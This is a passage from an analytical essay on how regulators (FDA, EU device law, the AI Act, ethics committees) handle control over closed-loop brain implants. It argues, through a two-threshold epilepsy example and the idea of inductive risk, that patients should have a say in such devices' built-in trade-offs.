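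Manufacturers should also set out how the device differs from ordinary care. In the FDA's example, which fits adaptive DBS well, clinicians may assess the patient comprehensively, while the device uses a single measured variable. If the sensor measures only a proxy, the manufacturer should establish how closely the proxy tracks what matters clinically and under what conditions it stops doing so. When a device gives oxygen to newborn babies, for example, a pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in their arteries from outside the body, so designers need to know how accurate the estimate is across all the babies who might need the device. The beta signal in Parkinson's disease is also a proxy, and probably a looser one.

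#### Starting, ending and losing automatic control

The FDA uses "entrance criteria" for the information a device needs before automatic control begins, and "exit criteria" for the information it gives the user when automatic control ends. An adaptive stimulator might need a usable brain signal and two confirmed treatment limits before automatic control begins. The patient's handset could then show why it ended and what fixed dose has replaced it.

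If the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode that does not hinder anyone who wants to take over. The FDA describes a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the staff, continues at a predetermined rate, and displays how much drug it has delivered, the patient's earlier vital signs, and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it prompts the staff to report what treatment they gave in the meantime.

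If a fallback mode depends on someone responding, the manufacturer should consider that person's reaction time, training and access to programming equipment. A prompt, trained response is much easier to arrange in an operating theatre than at home. A person with a brain stimulator may be asleep when the sensor fails, and her clinic may be closed until Monday. Her implant therefore needs a fallback dose of stimulation that is safe for days if nobody responds.

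The FDA also suggests limits on treatment where they suit the device, such as minimum and maximum doses, a maximum total dose over time, and a maximum rate of change. Existing implants have some of these limits, such as the daily maximum on the responsive neurostimulation (RNS) implant.

#### What the device should record and show

The log should contain the controller's variables, every mode change, the number of adjustments, the number of times a clinician intervened, and anything a user entered. An investigator can then work out why a device failed or harmed a patient. The FDA wants the instructions to state who has access to the log, but it does not recommend giving patients access.

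The interface should show current and past treatment, explain any change of mode, and warn the user when the device is near its limits. For example, it could show that the dose has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The FDA is also concerned that a controller may hide a patient's decline by increasing the treatment to keep the measured variable normal. No alarm sounds, although a nurse would have noticed the change if the device had not compensated for it.

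Martin, the patient in the invented case of under-treatment, never saw that his dose was falling while his signal stayed normal. His pause button made him an operator too, so a manufacturer that followed the guidance carefully would have considered what he needed to see to use the button.

#### Testing the people as well as the machine

Human factors testing examines whether people can operate a device safely, usually by watching them use it in a simulation. The FDA doubts that simulation is always enough for automated devices, because some mistakes appear only in real use. It recommends designing test scenarios and follow-up questions to detect complacency and automation bias. A manufacturer that expects users to recognise danger and step in should provide test results showing that this protection is adequate.

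That recommendation is demanding for an implant. If a company relied on patients to pause stimulation when their speech got worse, it would have to show that patients notice the change, suspect the stimulator and remember what to press. Some patients with Parkinson's might do all three easily, but others might blame the disease, as Martin did.

The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience failures in practice sessions, such as a warning that does not sound, so they learn to think critically about the automation. Training should also cover how to leave an automatic mode when the treatment seems wrong. The instructions should include steps for checking that every mode and safety feature still works after a software update.

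These recommendations give less attention to reporting effects than to any of the other six kinds of input. They concentrate on interaction between the user and the device, but a patient who reports slurred speech needs a person to respond. The guidance also does not specifically recommend how to design clinical studies, because devices and their risks vary so much. A manufacturer could therefore follow it closely without measuring how quickly a clinic responds to patients' complaints.

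### IEC 60601-1-10, the engineering standard

For many technical details, the FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method. IEC 60601-1-10 is an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for developing physiological closed-loop controllers. It covers how to specify a controller, analyse disturbances, design fallback modes, log data and write instructions that give users an accurate mental model of the device.

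Designers also have to specify how the body's response should follow the target. For example, a hypothetical pump adjusts a blood-pressure drug to keep a patient's pressure at 80. When the pressure drops to 60, the pump raises the dose. The pressure climbs to 88, then falls, and after six minutes it stays between 78 and 84, averaging 81. If the designers accept anything within four points of the target, the settling time is six minutes. The overshoot is eight points, and the average error after settling is one point.

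These figures measure how well a controller reaches its target, but not whether reaching it helps the patient. A stimulator could hold the beta signal at exactly the level the clinician wanted while the patient still shuffled and fell. The standard is also part of a series on medical electrical equipment in general, while the implanted parts of active devices have their own series, ISO 14708. A manufacturer of brain stimulators therefore has to adapt the closed-loop standard to a device inside the body, where nobody can inspect or unplug it.

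### What the FDA has since said about artificial intelligence

Since 2023, the FDA has published several documents about artificial intelligence in medical devices. In August 2025, it updated its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which cover software updates agreed in advance. A broader document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), was still a draft in July 2026.

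The FDA draft recommends what a manufacturer should include in its application and how it should manage the software over the device's life. Its appendices cover usability evaluation and give an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. A model card could help a clinician explain a learning controller to a patient, but it describes the model the manufacturer tested and may no longer be accurate if the controller changes after it is implanted.

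For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put the final version of this guidance on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels, along with guidance on the human factors information that applications should contain. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that artificial intelligence was again among the priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA's newest ideas concern generative artificial intelligence, which produces text or other open-ended output. On 18 August, the agency published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance.

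In its discussion paper, the FDA proposes rating a device's risk on two scales. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one scale runs from devices that only provide information to those that act entirely on their own, and the other measures the harm an incorrect output could cause. A device under continuous clinical supervision would differ in risk from a fully autonomous one. The FDA also asks whether output meant for patients is inherently riskier than output meant for professionals.

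An implant that used generative AI to set its own dose would rate high on both scales, because no clinician watches an implant continuously and a wrong dose could do serious harm. An ICD also acts without supervision and can do serious harm, but the paper does not cover it because it follows rules instead of using generative AI. The two scales would be useful for all implants, whatever software they run.

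The FDA is also considering a "competency assessment" that borrows from how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then show in real or realistic clinical conditions that it works as intended. For the second stage, the FDA mentions alternatives to a new trial, such as using past patient data or running the device without letting it affect care. By the time of *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

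### European device law

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places active implants in its highest risk class. The manufacturer must show that the device performs as intended and that its remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. A notified body then reviews the technical file and the clinical evidence and checks the company's quality system. For many high-risk implants, it must also submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent expert panel for review.

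As in the United States, the reviewers examine how people use the device. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of mistakes, taking into account the intended users' training and knowledge. Patients must also receive an implant card and information about warnings, precautions and the device's expected lifetime. These requirements help a patient understand her implant, but they do not entitle her to adjust it or see its recordings.

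European law does more to help people report effects. Manufacturers must collect information about a device throughout its life and report serious incidents, and each country must encourage and enable patients, users and health professionals to report suspected serious incidents. The FDA also accepts reports directly from patients. In Europe, an incident normally counts as serious only if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. If a stimulator left a patient a little slower all day, that effect might never meet the threshold, and only the patient's clinic would then be likely to act on a report.

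The European Commission proposed a reform of this law in December 2025, mainly to simplify it. Some outside groups wanted the reform to be more cautious about brain implants. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* calls for a risk-based approach that follows the precautionary principle, and for laws that distinguish treatment from enhancement. Tavallaii and colleagues point out that a clinician can move between the two by changing a parameter.

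### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

An implant that uses artificial intelligence may also come under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment, as active implants do. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably excludes the threshold controllers in adaptive DBS and the usual rules in an ICD. A learning controller would almost certainly count as AI.

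Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the device or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital.

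The people who oversee the system need to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. For an implant, the safe state may be a fixed dose rather than a full shutdown, since switching off a device such as a pacemaker could kill the patient.

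Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Neither article guarantees the patient a role. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would cover the hospital but not a patient at home. A manufacturer could argue that it has met Article 14 by giving the neurologist a programmer with an override. But the neurologist may see the patient only every three months, and Article 14 requires effective oversight throughout the period of use. That wording supports giving the patient a stop button but does not expressly require it.

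These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to August 2028. The Commission's proposed reform of device law would also move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. Article 14 would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission would have to take its requirements into account when writing further rules under device law. A manufacturer designing a learning implant for 2028 needs to check which list applies by then.

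Even in full force, the Act would be an imperfect fit. Legislators did not design it for devices that read or alter brain activity, according to *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026), a summary of research from the Open University of Catalonia. Some scholars have called for new human rights to protect the mind (neurorights), but their campaign has lost momentum. Even the Neurorights Foundation has removed the call for new rights from its website, according to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*. Patients are therefore likely to depend on device law and general human rights for some time.

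### Research ethics committees

Before an implant reaches the market, researchers usually have to test it on people, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. American committees, known as institutional review boards, must have at least five members, including at least one with mainly non-scientific interests and at least one with no other connection to the institution. For FDA-regulated research, the boards check that researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that recruitment is fair, and that participants can give informed consent. Where appropriate, they also check safety monitoring and privacy. They review continuing studies of high-risk devices at least once a year.

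These duties lead ethics committees to consider a patient's experience more closely than regulators usually do. A committee can ask whom a participant should call if she feels worse, whether she can pause the device, and who will see her brain recordings. It can also refuse to approve a study until the answers improve. Participants may leave a trial at any time without penalty, but they may still have the implant, so a careful committee also asks what will happen to it afterwards. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, expects researchers and sponsors to arrange post-trial care in advance for participants who still need a treatment that has helped them.

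The committees' role largely ends when the product is on the market, because their authority covers research and not ordinary care. A neurologist who programs an approved stimulator is treating a patient, so she doesn't need a committee's permission for the limits she chooses. Committees become involved again if the manufacturer or a hospital runs another study. Even during a trial, under US rules for federally funded research, committees should not count the long-range effects of applying the results, such as those on public policy, among the risks. A committee reviewing a 30-person trial of a learning controller should therefore consider the risks to those participants, but not the possible effects of 30,000 people later receiving one.

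Under American law, a humanitarian device exemption lets a company sell a device for a rare condition, one that affects no more than 8,000 people in the country a year, by showing probable benefit instead of effectiveness. A hospital's review board, or a similar local committee, must normally approve the device's use there, even for ordinary treatment. The FDA granted such an exemption in 2009 to Medtronic's stimulator for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). If Nadia, the invented patient who wanted a better mood, had a device of this kind, a committee would have had to approve its use at her hospital, but it would not normally have decided whether her current should be 3.0 or 4.0 mA.

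#### How published studies discuss ethics

Published trials reveal little about what ethics committees discuss. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, examined 66 studies of closed-loop systems and found only one with a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. Mentions of ethics in the others were mostly statements that a committee had approved the study or that the researchers had followed the rules.

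The reviewers classified 62 of the 66 studies as tests of last-resort treatments for vulnerable people, and 11 included children. In 38, the researchers justified the new treatment partly by explaining that existing ones did not work well enough. The lack of adequate alternatives is a good reason to run a trial, but it may also have made participants feel they had little choice.

The studies gave more attention to physical safety than to quality of life. Fifty-six addressed adverse effects, and about a third asserted that the system was safe, although only five referred to a safety assessment by a regulator such as the FDA. Nine studies measured quality of life before treatment and 15 measured it afterwards. The nine that compared the two using standard questionnaires all reported significant improvement, but these results don't show whether patients improved in the studies that did not measure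 it.

Four papers in the review reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour among participants. In one study of RNS, 9.8% of participants had such thoughts or behaviour, and most of those who did had a history of depression. An earlier study found no significant difference between people who received stimulation and those whose device was switched off. These findings support monitoring participants' mood even when the device is treating their seizures, though they do not show that stimulation caused the events.

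The review relies on journal articles, which don't record committee meetings, so researchers may have discussed consent and control at length without writing about it. Several of the 66 studies also appear to describe the same groups of RNS patients, and a few tested systems with no implant, some of them on healthy volunteers. The results are therefore better evidence about reporting than about the quality of ethical review. Poor reporting is still a problem, because it keeps later committees from learning how an earlier trial let patients pause a device and whether they did.

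The reviewers recommend that regulators require standard templates for documenting ethical issues and that review board members receive training. They also want patients to help develop guidelines, which experts would update regularly. A template would make studies easier to compare. But if researchers had to report only whether a committee had approved the study, they could complete the template without any more reflection than they show now. A more useful template would require them to report who could stop the device, how often anyone did, and what happened next.

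### International statements on human control

Three recent documents set out broader principles. None is legally binding, though governments and professional bodies can use them when they write rules.

The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Curtis, who represents UNESCO in New Delhi, writes in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* that 24 experts prepared it using more than 8,000 contributions from 120 countries. Curtis lists "meaningful human oversight" among the Recommendation's principles, along with mental privacy, cognitive liberty, transparency and accountability.

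The recommendation covers consumer products as well as medical devices. Curtis worries most about companies that collect and sell brain data without strict limits, which he thinks threatens autonomy as well as privacy. His concern supports giving patients a say over who sees their recordings, but it offers less support to someone like Benjamin Stecher, who wanted to make small adjustments to his own treatment. Like "meaningful human control", the phrase "meaningful human oversight" doesn't specify which human should be responsible for it.

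More than 100 medical leaders signed the Declaration of Sydney, a text on artificial intelligence in neurosurgery, at a conference in February 2026, according to *Sydney Declaration promises safeguards as AI reshapes frontiers of neurosurgery* (Di Ieva, 2026). The declaration's 15 articles include human oversight and clinical accountability, mental integrity, monitoring after deployment and the governance of brain-computer interfaces. Di Ieva, the neurosurgeon who organised the conference, insists that responsibility for surgical decisions can never pass to software.

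This principle works well when software recommends an operation and a surgeon decides whether to perform it, but it needs some adaptation for an implant that makes thousands of adjustments without the surgeon present. The surgeon can still answer for choosing the device, and the neurologist for setting its limits. Di Ieva describes a future in which patients and several kinds of specialist decide on care together, and he calls on governments and regulators to enforce the declaration alongside existing laws. Until they do, the declaration depends on the commitment of its signatories and of the hospitals that choose to follow it.

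The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, is more concerned with organisations than with individual devices. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, published on 8 September 2026, the group warns about the systems through which companies collect brain data, train models on it and use those models to influence people. It accepts that many of the abilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, and wants regulation to be proportionate to both what exists now and plausible future developments.

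According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group recommends protecting people from "disproportionate control" when others use brain data, or conclusions drawn from it, in decisions with serious consequences. An example might be an insurer using recordings from a patient's stimulator to refuse her cover. The group also calls for a review of whether existing EU laws are adequate, and for more public capacity to govern these systems. Its advice would give public authorities a larger role in controlling the databases and models behind an implant, but the patient and her clinician would still have to work out who may change the dose.

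## Whether control over an implant is a question for regulators

Regulators check whether people can use the controls on an implant, but they rarely ask whether patients should have had more control, or less. On one view they are right not to ask. How a device divides control between its software, the clinician and the patient is an engineering decision, like the size of the battery, and the manufacturer is best placed to make it. The opposing argument treats the division of control as a public question:

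1. Every controller builds in trade-offs, for example between treating too often and too seldom.
2. Some of these trade-offs are value judgements on which reasonable patients differ.
3. People who have to live with a value judgement should have a say in it.
4. After a regulator approves the device, neither the patient nor the clinician can change the judgement.
5. The authority that approves the device should therefore examine who can make and change such judgements.

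A regulator could examine who decides whether an implant is set for steady hands or clear speech without making that decision for anyone, so the conclusion requires less of regulators than it may seem to.

### Two thresholds and ten seizures

Suppose an epilepsy implant can use either of two detection thresholds, and treatment stops every seizure the device detects. The lower threshold responds to weaker signs of a seizure. Engineers test both thresholds on the same month of recordings from one patient, who had ten seizures.

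| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures treated | 9 | 7 |
| Seizures missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms treated | 20 | 4 |
| All treatments | 29 | 11 |
| Share of treatments that were needed | 31% | 64% |

The low threshold stops two more seizures a month but delivers 16 more unnecessary treatments, or eight for each extra seizure stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the patient. Tom repairs roofs, so a seizure at work could kill him, and he doesn't feel the stimulation. He would accept far more than eight unnecessary treatments to avoid one seizure. Leila is an interpreter whose seizures are brief and have never injured her, but each burst of stimulation makes her lose words for a minute. She would rather have the two extra seizures than 16 more interruptions.

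Testing can resolve much of the uncertainty about the two thresholds. The low threshold caught two more seizures out of ten, but ten seizures are too few to measure the difference accurately, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. If the difference in false alarms stayed the same, stopping one more seizure could mean as few as three unnecessary treatments or as many as 60. Recordings of thousands of seizures would narrow that range. Trials could also show how long the stimulation disrupts speech, how fast it drains the battery, and whether years of unnecessary treatment do any harm.

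Engineers may be able to remove the dilemma. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains that changing a test's standard of evidence only trades one kind of error for the other, and that reducing both requires a better test. If a second sensor let the implant miss only one seizure and treat only four false alarms, Tom and Leila would both want that sensor, and nobody would need to ask about their values.

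Until someone builds that sensor, more data will not settle which threshold Tom and Leila should each use. They could agree that the trade-off involves exactly eight unnecessary treatments and still choose differently. The first two premises therefore hold for this device, but the second does not hold for every trade-off. In the MADIT-RIT trial of defibrillators, one setting reduced both inappropriate treatment and deaths, so few patients would have had a reason to prefer the old setting.

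### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have a name for the problem of deciding how much evidence is enough. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and the term comes from Carl Hempel. Richard Rudner had made the main argument earlier, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
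2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argues that people should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

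Each time a brain signal crosses an implant's threshold, the device acts as if a seizure were starting, though the evidence may be wrong. Whoever sets the threshold decides how strong that evidence must be, and so how bad a missed seizure is compared with a false alarm. The same issue arises in deciding which brain signals to trust at all. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues asked how well validated a signal must be before a device may use it to deliver treatment in real time.

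The classic objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answers that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires enough evidence. Douglas discusses a similar objection from Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who think the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences of error. She replies that scientists have too much authority to disclaim those consequences. They also make risky choices long before they report anything, when they select a method, classify the data and interpret the results, and decision-makers never see many of these choices.

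Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Other critics want risk assessors to estimate the facts as neutrally as they can and leave values to a separate, explicit decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright argue in *reply to MacGillivray* that inductive risk is not confined to a particular kind of statistical test, because almost any scientific inference can be wrong.

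Jeffrey and McMullin's proposal is more practical for implants than for much of science. A manufacturer could include both thresholds in the device, publish their error rates, and let Tom and Leila choose with their neurologists. Inductive risk shows that somebody's values have to determine the threshold, but not that those values should be the engineer's or the regulator's.

Douglas's point about early, hidden choices is the better reason for outside review. Suppose an expert reviews the month of recordings again and decides that three of the low threshold's 20 false alarms were very short seizures, which the high threshold ignored. There were then 13 seizures. The low threshold caught 12 of them with 17 false alarms, and the high one caught seven with four. Choosing the low threshold now means fewer than three extra unnecessary treatments for each additional seizure stopped, down from eight,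 although the device has not changed. A patient who saw only the final error rates would not know that they depended on what the expert counted as a seizure, but a regulator can ask about this.

### Having a say, and being able to change the device

It is less obvious that people should have a say in the value judgements they live with. Airline passengers have no say in how far apart air traffic controllers keep planes, and few complain. A patient also consents to her implant, so she has arguably already accepted its trade-offs.

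Nearly all passengers want the same thing from air traffic control, but Tom and Leila want different things from their implants. Consent also protects people best when they can refuse one product and buy another. Most studies of closed-loop devices have tested them as a last resort, and someone whose only alternative is uncontrolled epilepsy may accept a device with a threshold she dislikes. The premise is therefore most convincing when patients want different things, the judgement affects them greatly, and they have no good alternative.

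Even then, having "a say" could mean choosing for oneself or helping to write a rule for everyone. Leila needs to be able to choose her own threshold. She also needs a say, at least through a representative, in whether the manufacturer offers a choice of thresholds.

The fourth premise, as it stands, is false for most of today's implants. Clinicians can change the detection settings in responsive neurostimulation (RNS) and the limits in adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) years after approval, though only within the options built into the device. A neurologist can switch a patient between Medtronic's two adaptive modes, but she cannot add a third or make the stimulator respond to the patient's walking instead of the beta signal. The premise should be that a device's design determines which value judgements patients and clinicians can later change.

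With that correction, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that the regulator should examine which choices a device's design rules out and who gets to make the remaining ones. The regulator is well placed to do this because approval is the last point at which an outsider can routinely make a manufacturer change a device before surgeons implant it in thousands of people. Courts act only after somebody has been hurt, and in the United States they seldom hear claims about the design of the highest-risk devices.

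### Does technical review already cover control?

Engineers can reply that regulators already examine control when they review safety and usability. If a patient cannot stop an implant that is hurting her, a competent safety review should identify that as a hazard. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) describes how the manufacturer breaks the use of a device into small tasks and lists what users could get wrong at each one. The manufacturer then reduces the risks, preferably by making the design itself safe, and relies on warnings and instructions only as a last resort. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the agency also asks who will operate the device and which settings they can change. A separate review of control might only repeat this work and give manufacturers conflicting instructions.

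This is a good objection where poor control leads to injury, but it does not help Leila. Both thresholds could pass a safety review. A device that offered only the low one would cause no harm that reviewers measure, but it would suit other people better than it suited her.

The people who advise on technical guidance may also be unlikely to raise her problem. The FDA describes the workshop behind its closed-loop guidance as a forum for manufacturers, clinical users and academics. Soon after the deadline for comments on the agency's draft, 17 were available. Eglovitch (2022) reports in *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* that they came from device companies, a hospital and a clinical research organisation. The comments Eglovitch describes asked for a wider scope, more examples of sensor faults and a standard format for risk analysis. None concerned how much control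 a patient should have.

### Are regulators entitled and able to judge values?

A regulator's staff know about electronics, statistics and disease, but they have no special knowledge of how much a minute of lost speech should matter to an interpreter, and nobody elected them to decide. Their legal mandate is also limited. In *Drugs' Other Adverse-Effects*, Konnoth finds that the FDA does not systematically consider effects of drugs that do not act directly on the recipient's body, such as hepatitis C treatments that threaten to bankrupt state health programmes. An agency that leaves out effects that large seems an odd choice to decide who should control a stimulator.

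Regulators can struggle even with new technical questions. *Transforming healthcare through in-body bioelectronic systems* (Ceto, Elshove and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have no established framework for electronic implants designed to dissolve in the body, so each approval is a learning process. An agency in that position might handle questions of value badly.

But regulators make value judgements even when they don't discuss them. Technology and Society's *Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2026) describes the FDA's assessment of drugs as a judgement about how meaningful a benefit is, how acceptable a risk is and how much uncertainty to tolerate. The agency makes similar judgements about devices when it decides whether probable benefits outweigh probable risks. If it approves an implant with only the low threshold, it implicitly accepts the manufacturer's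 view that one more seizure is worse than eight false alarms.

The objection does show that a regulator should not decide whether Leila's speech matters more than her seizures, since it has no good basis for doing so. But it can ask a manufacturer who can change the threshold, and why patients cannot, without deciding that. The legal part of the objection is harder to answer. An American regulator can probably require a stop control under its existing duty to ensure safety. If it required patient control purely because patients are entitled to it, the manufacturer could reasonably argue that this needs a new law.

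### What would review cost patients who are waiting?

Regulators can err by approving a bad product or by holding up a good one. *Drug Regulation and the Inductive Risk Calculus* (2017) applies inductive risk to this choice and notes that wrongly rejecting a good drug denies the public a valuable treatment and needlessly harms the company. Critics of the FDA have long complained that it worries too much about approving bad products, because their victims are visible and the people who go without a good product usually aren't.

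Delaying an implant's approval can deprive patients of substantial benefits. In Medtronic's trial, the slower mode of adaptive deep brain stimulation appeared to give patients an extra 1.3 hours of good movement a day. At that rate, if a review of who should control the implant had delayed approval by six months, each person waiting would have lost about 237 hours of good movement. The true gain may be smaller, but it would still matter to people who are losing their ability to move.

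The delay depends mostly on when the regulator asks about control. A manufacturer that learns of a requirement after finishing its trials may have to redesign the device and test it again. One that knows from the start can include the answer in its application, for reviewers to read with everything else. The FDA's 2020 summary likewise calls for developers to involve patients and clinicians early, before risks become part of routine care. A regulator could also limit the review to devices that act without supervision and to updates that change who controls something. Some burden would remain, particularly for small firms, so regulators should ask few questions.

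### Would adjustable devices make review unnecessary?

Tom and Leila need a neurologist who listens and a device that offers both thresholds, rather than a regulator to find the right threshold for the average patient. Clinicians can also respond to things no regulator could foresee, such as a new job or a bad reaction to a drug, whereas a public rule tends to be the same for everyone and slow to change. This objection is the most persuasive because it starts from the same disagreement between patients as the argument for review.

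This objection is decisive against a regulator that wants to choose the threshold itself. But clinicians can adjust a threshold only if the manufacturer makes it adjustable, and manufacturers have reasons not to. Every additional setting needs testing, instructions and support, and clinicians can make mistakes with complicated menus. A company might sensibly decide that one threshold is enough for most customers. Leila's neurologist would then be unable to adjust the threshold, even if she understood what Leila wanted.

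Default settings also matter. Suppose the implant offers both thresholds but ships set to the low one, and eight in ten clinics never change it. The manufacturer has then made the choice for most patients, though a reviewer who looked only at the list of settings would think clinicians were making it. The regulator could ask why the company chose that default and whether the training prompts clinicians to discuss it with patients.

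Clinical judgement is distinct from regulatory review but depends partly on it, because a clinician can adapt the treatment to the patient only within what the approved device allows.

### Ways to bring patients and the public in

A regulator that examines control over an implant needs to find out what patients want, and its own staff are a poor guide to that. Forms of patient participation differ in who takes part, how early they do so and what power they have.

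| Method | Who takes part | When | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient preference study | A sample of patients | Usually before approval | Provides evidence that a regulator may weigh |
| Patient Engagement Advisory Committee | Patients, caregivers and patient advocates | When the FDA calls a meeting | Non-binding advice |
| Patients in design teams | Patients whom the company invites | Before the design is final | Whatever the company grants |
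| Professional standards | Mainly clinicians and engineers | Before or after approval | Depends on whether others adopt them |
| Mixed international task force | Patients, public, clinicians, engineers, ethicists and lawyers | At regular meetings | Not yet settled |

#### Patient preference studies

These studies estimate how much of one benefit patients would give up for another. Researchers typically show each participant several pairs of hypothetical devices, such as one that misses fewer seizures and one that interrupts speech less, and base the estimate on which device participants choose from each pair.

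Suppose 200 people with epilepsy take part in a study of the two thresholds. The results suggest that 120 would accept more than eight unnecessary treatments to stop one more seizure, and 80 would not. If the regulator followed the majority, it would approve only the low threshold and give 80 people the wrong device. This disagreement is a reason to require both thresholds. If 195 people had agreed, a single threshold would have been easier to defend.

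Studies of patients' preferences can affect whether regulators approve a device. In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. Patients in its trial lost 8.5% more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the 10% target. The FDA said it had also considered a survey it had sponsored, in which some patients were willing to accept the risks of such an implant for the expected weight loss. The survey did not cover who should control the implant, but researchers could use the same method to study that.

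#### The Patient Engagement Advisory Committee

Control over an implant would fit easily within the remit of the FDA's Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, which advises the agency's device centre on matters that affect patients. That remit includes patient preferences, the weighing of benefits and risks, device labels and quality of life (American College of Radiology, 2020). The FDA web page *CDRH Patient Engagement Advisory Committee* (2021) describes the committee as the first and only one made up entirely of patients, caregivers and people who represent them.

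On 22 October 2020, the committee met online to discuss artificial intelligence in medical devices. The meeting notice, FDA's *October 22, 2020* (2020), listed three topics: the data software learns from, the information patients receive, and what affects their trust. Members of the public had an hour to speak, and up to 150 could join smaller discussion groups. Jercich reported in *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI* that officials stressed the need to train algorithms on diverse data.

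Besides the three topics, the agency's briefing for the meeting described six levels of autonomy, borrowed from self-driving cars, and suggested that at higher levels more responsibility may shift to the people who develop and deploy the device. It also warned that algorithms may miss context that a clinician would notice. But the committee's agenda did not include the question of who should be able to stop or adjust an autonomous device. A summary of the committee's recommendations by Gray, Chittooran and Khatri (2020) lists the same three subjects as the notice.

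The FDA later held a public workshop on the transparency of devices that use artificial intelligence, and called it a direct response to feedback that included the committee's meeting. Patients thus helped to put transparency on the agency's agenda, although a workshop does not decide anything about a particular device. The FDA has also created a Digital Health Advisory Committee, which will advise on machine learning among other subjects, according to Pink Sheet's *Outside Intelligence About Artificial Intelligence*. A question about control over a learning implant could go to either committee, so the agency would need to make sure that one of them took it up.

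#### Design teams and professional standards

Patients who join a design team can influence a device while changes are still easy to make. If Leila had been there when the engineers chose the detector, she could have asked for a second threshold before anyone wrote the software. But the company selects its advisers and can ignore them, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from telling other patients what happened. There is little evidence that such patients have changed who controls an implant. The best evidence that users can improve a closed-loop device comes from people with diabetes who wrote their own insulin algorithms without an invitation from any company.

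Professional standards can change how devices already in use are programmed. In 2015, after trials such as MADIT-RIT, four heart rhythm societies jointly advised clinicians to program defibrillators to wait longer before treating and to treat only faster rhythms. Clinicians could apply that advice to existing patients without new hardware or a new approval. Such standards work well when research shows that one setting is better for nearly everyone. They are less suited to Tom and Leila's disagreement, unless they include asking patients what they prefer.

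#### The proposed task force

Kellmeyer and colleagues propose an independent task force on closed-loop brain devices that includes patient advocates and members of the public as well as doctors, engineers, computer scientists, ethicists and lawyers. It would meet locally and internationally, run focus groups, and develop an ethical and legal framework. They leave open whether the framework's principles should be binding or only guide researchers and policy makers.

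The proposal draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rules are legitimate when they emerge from open discussion among the people they affect. Kellmeyer and colleagues want to avoid "expertocratic" regulation, which specialists impose without properly consulting the most vulnerable people, here severely ill patients and their families. They cite the 2015 international summit on human gene editing as a similar initiative.

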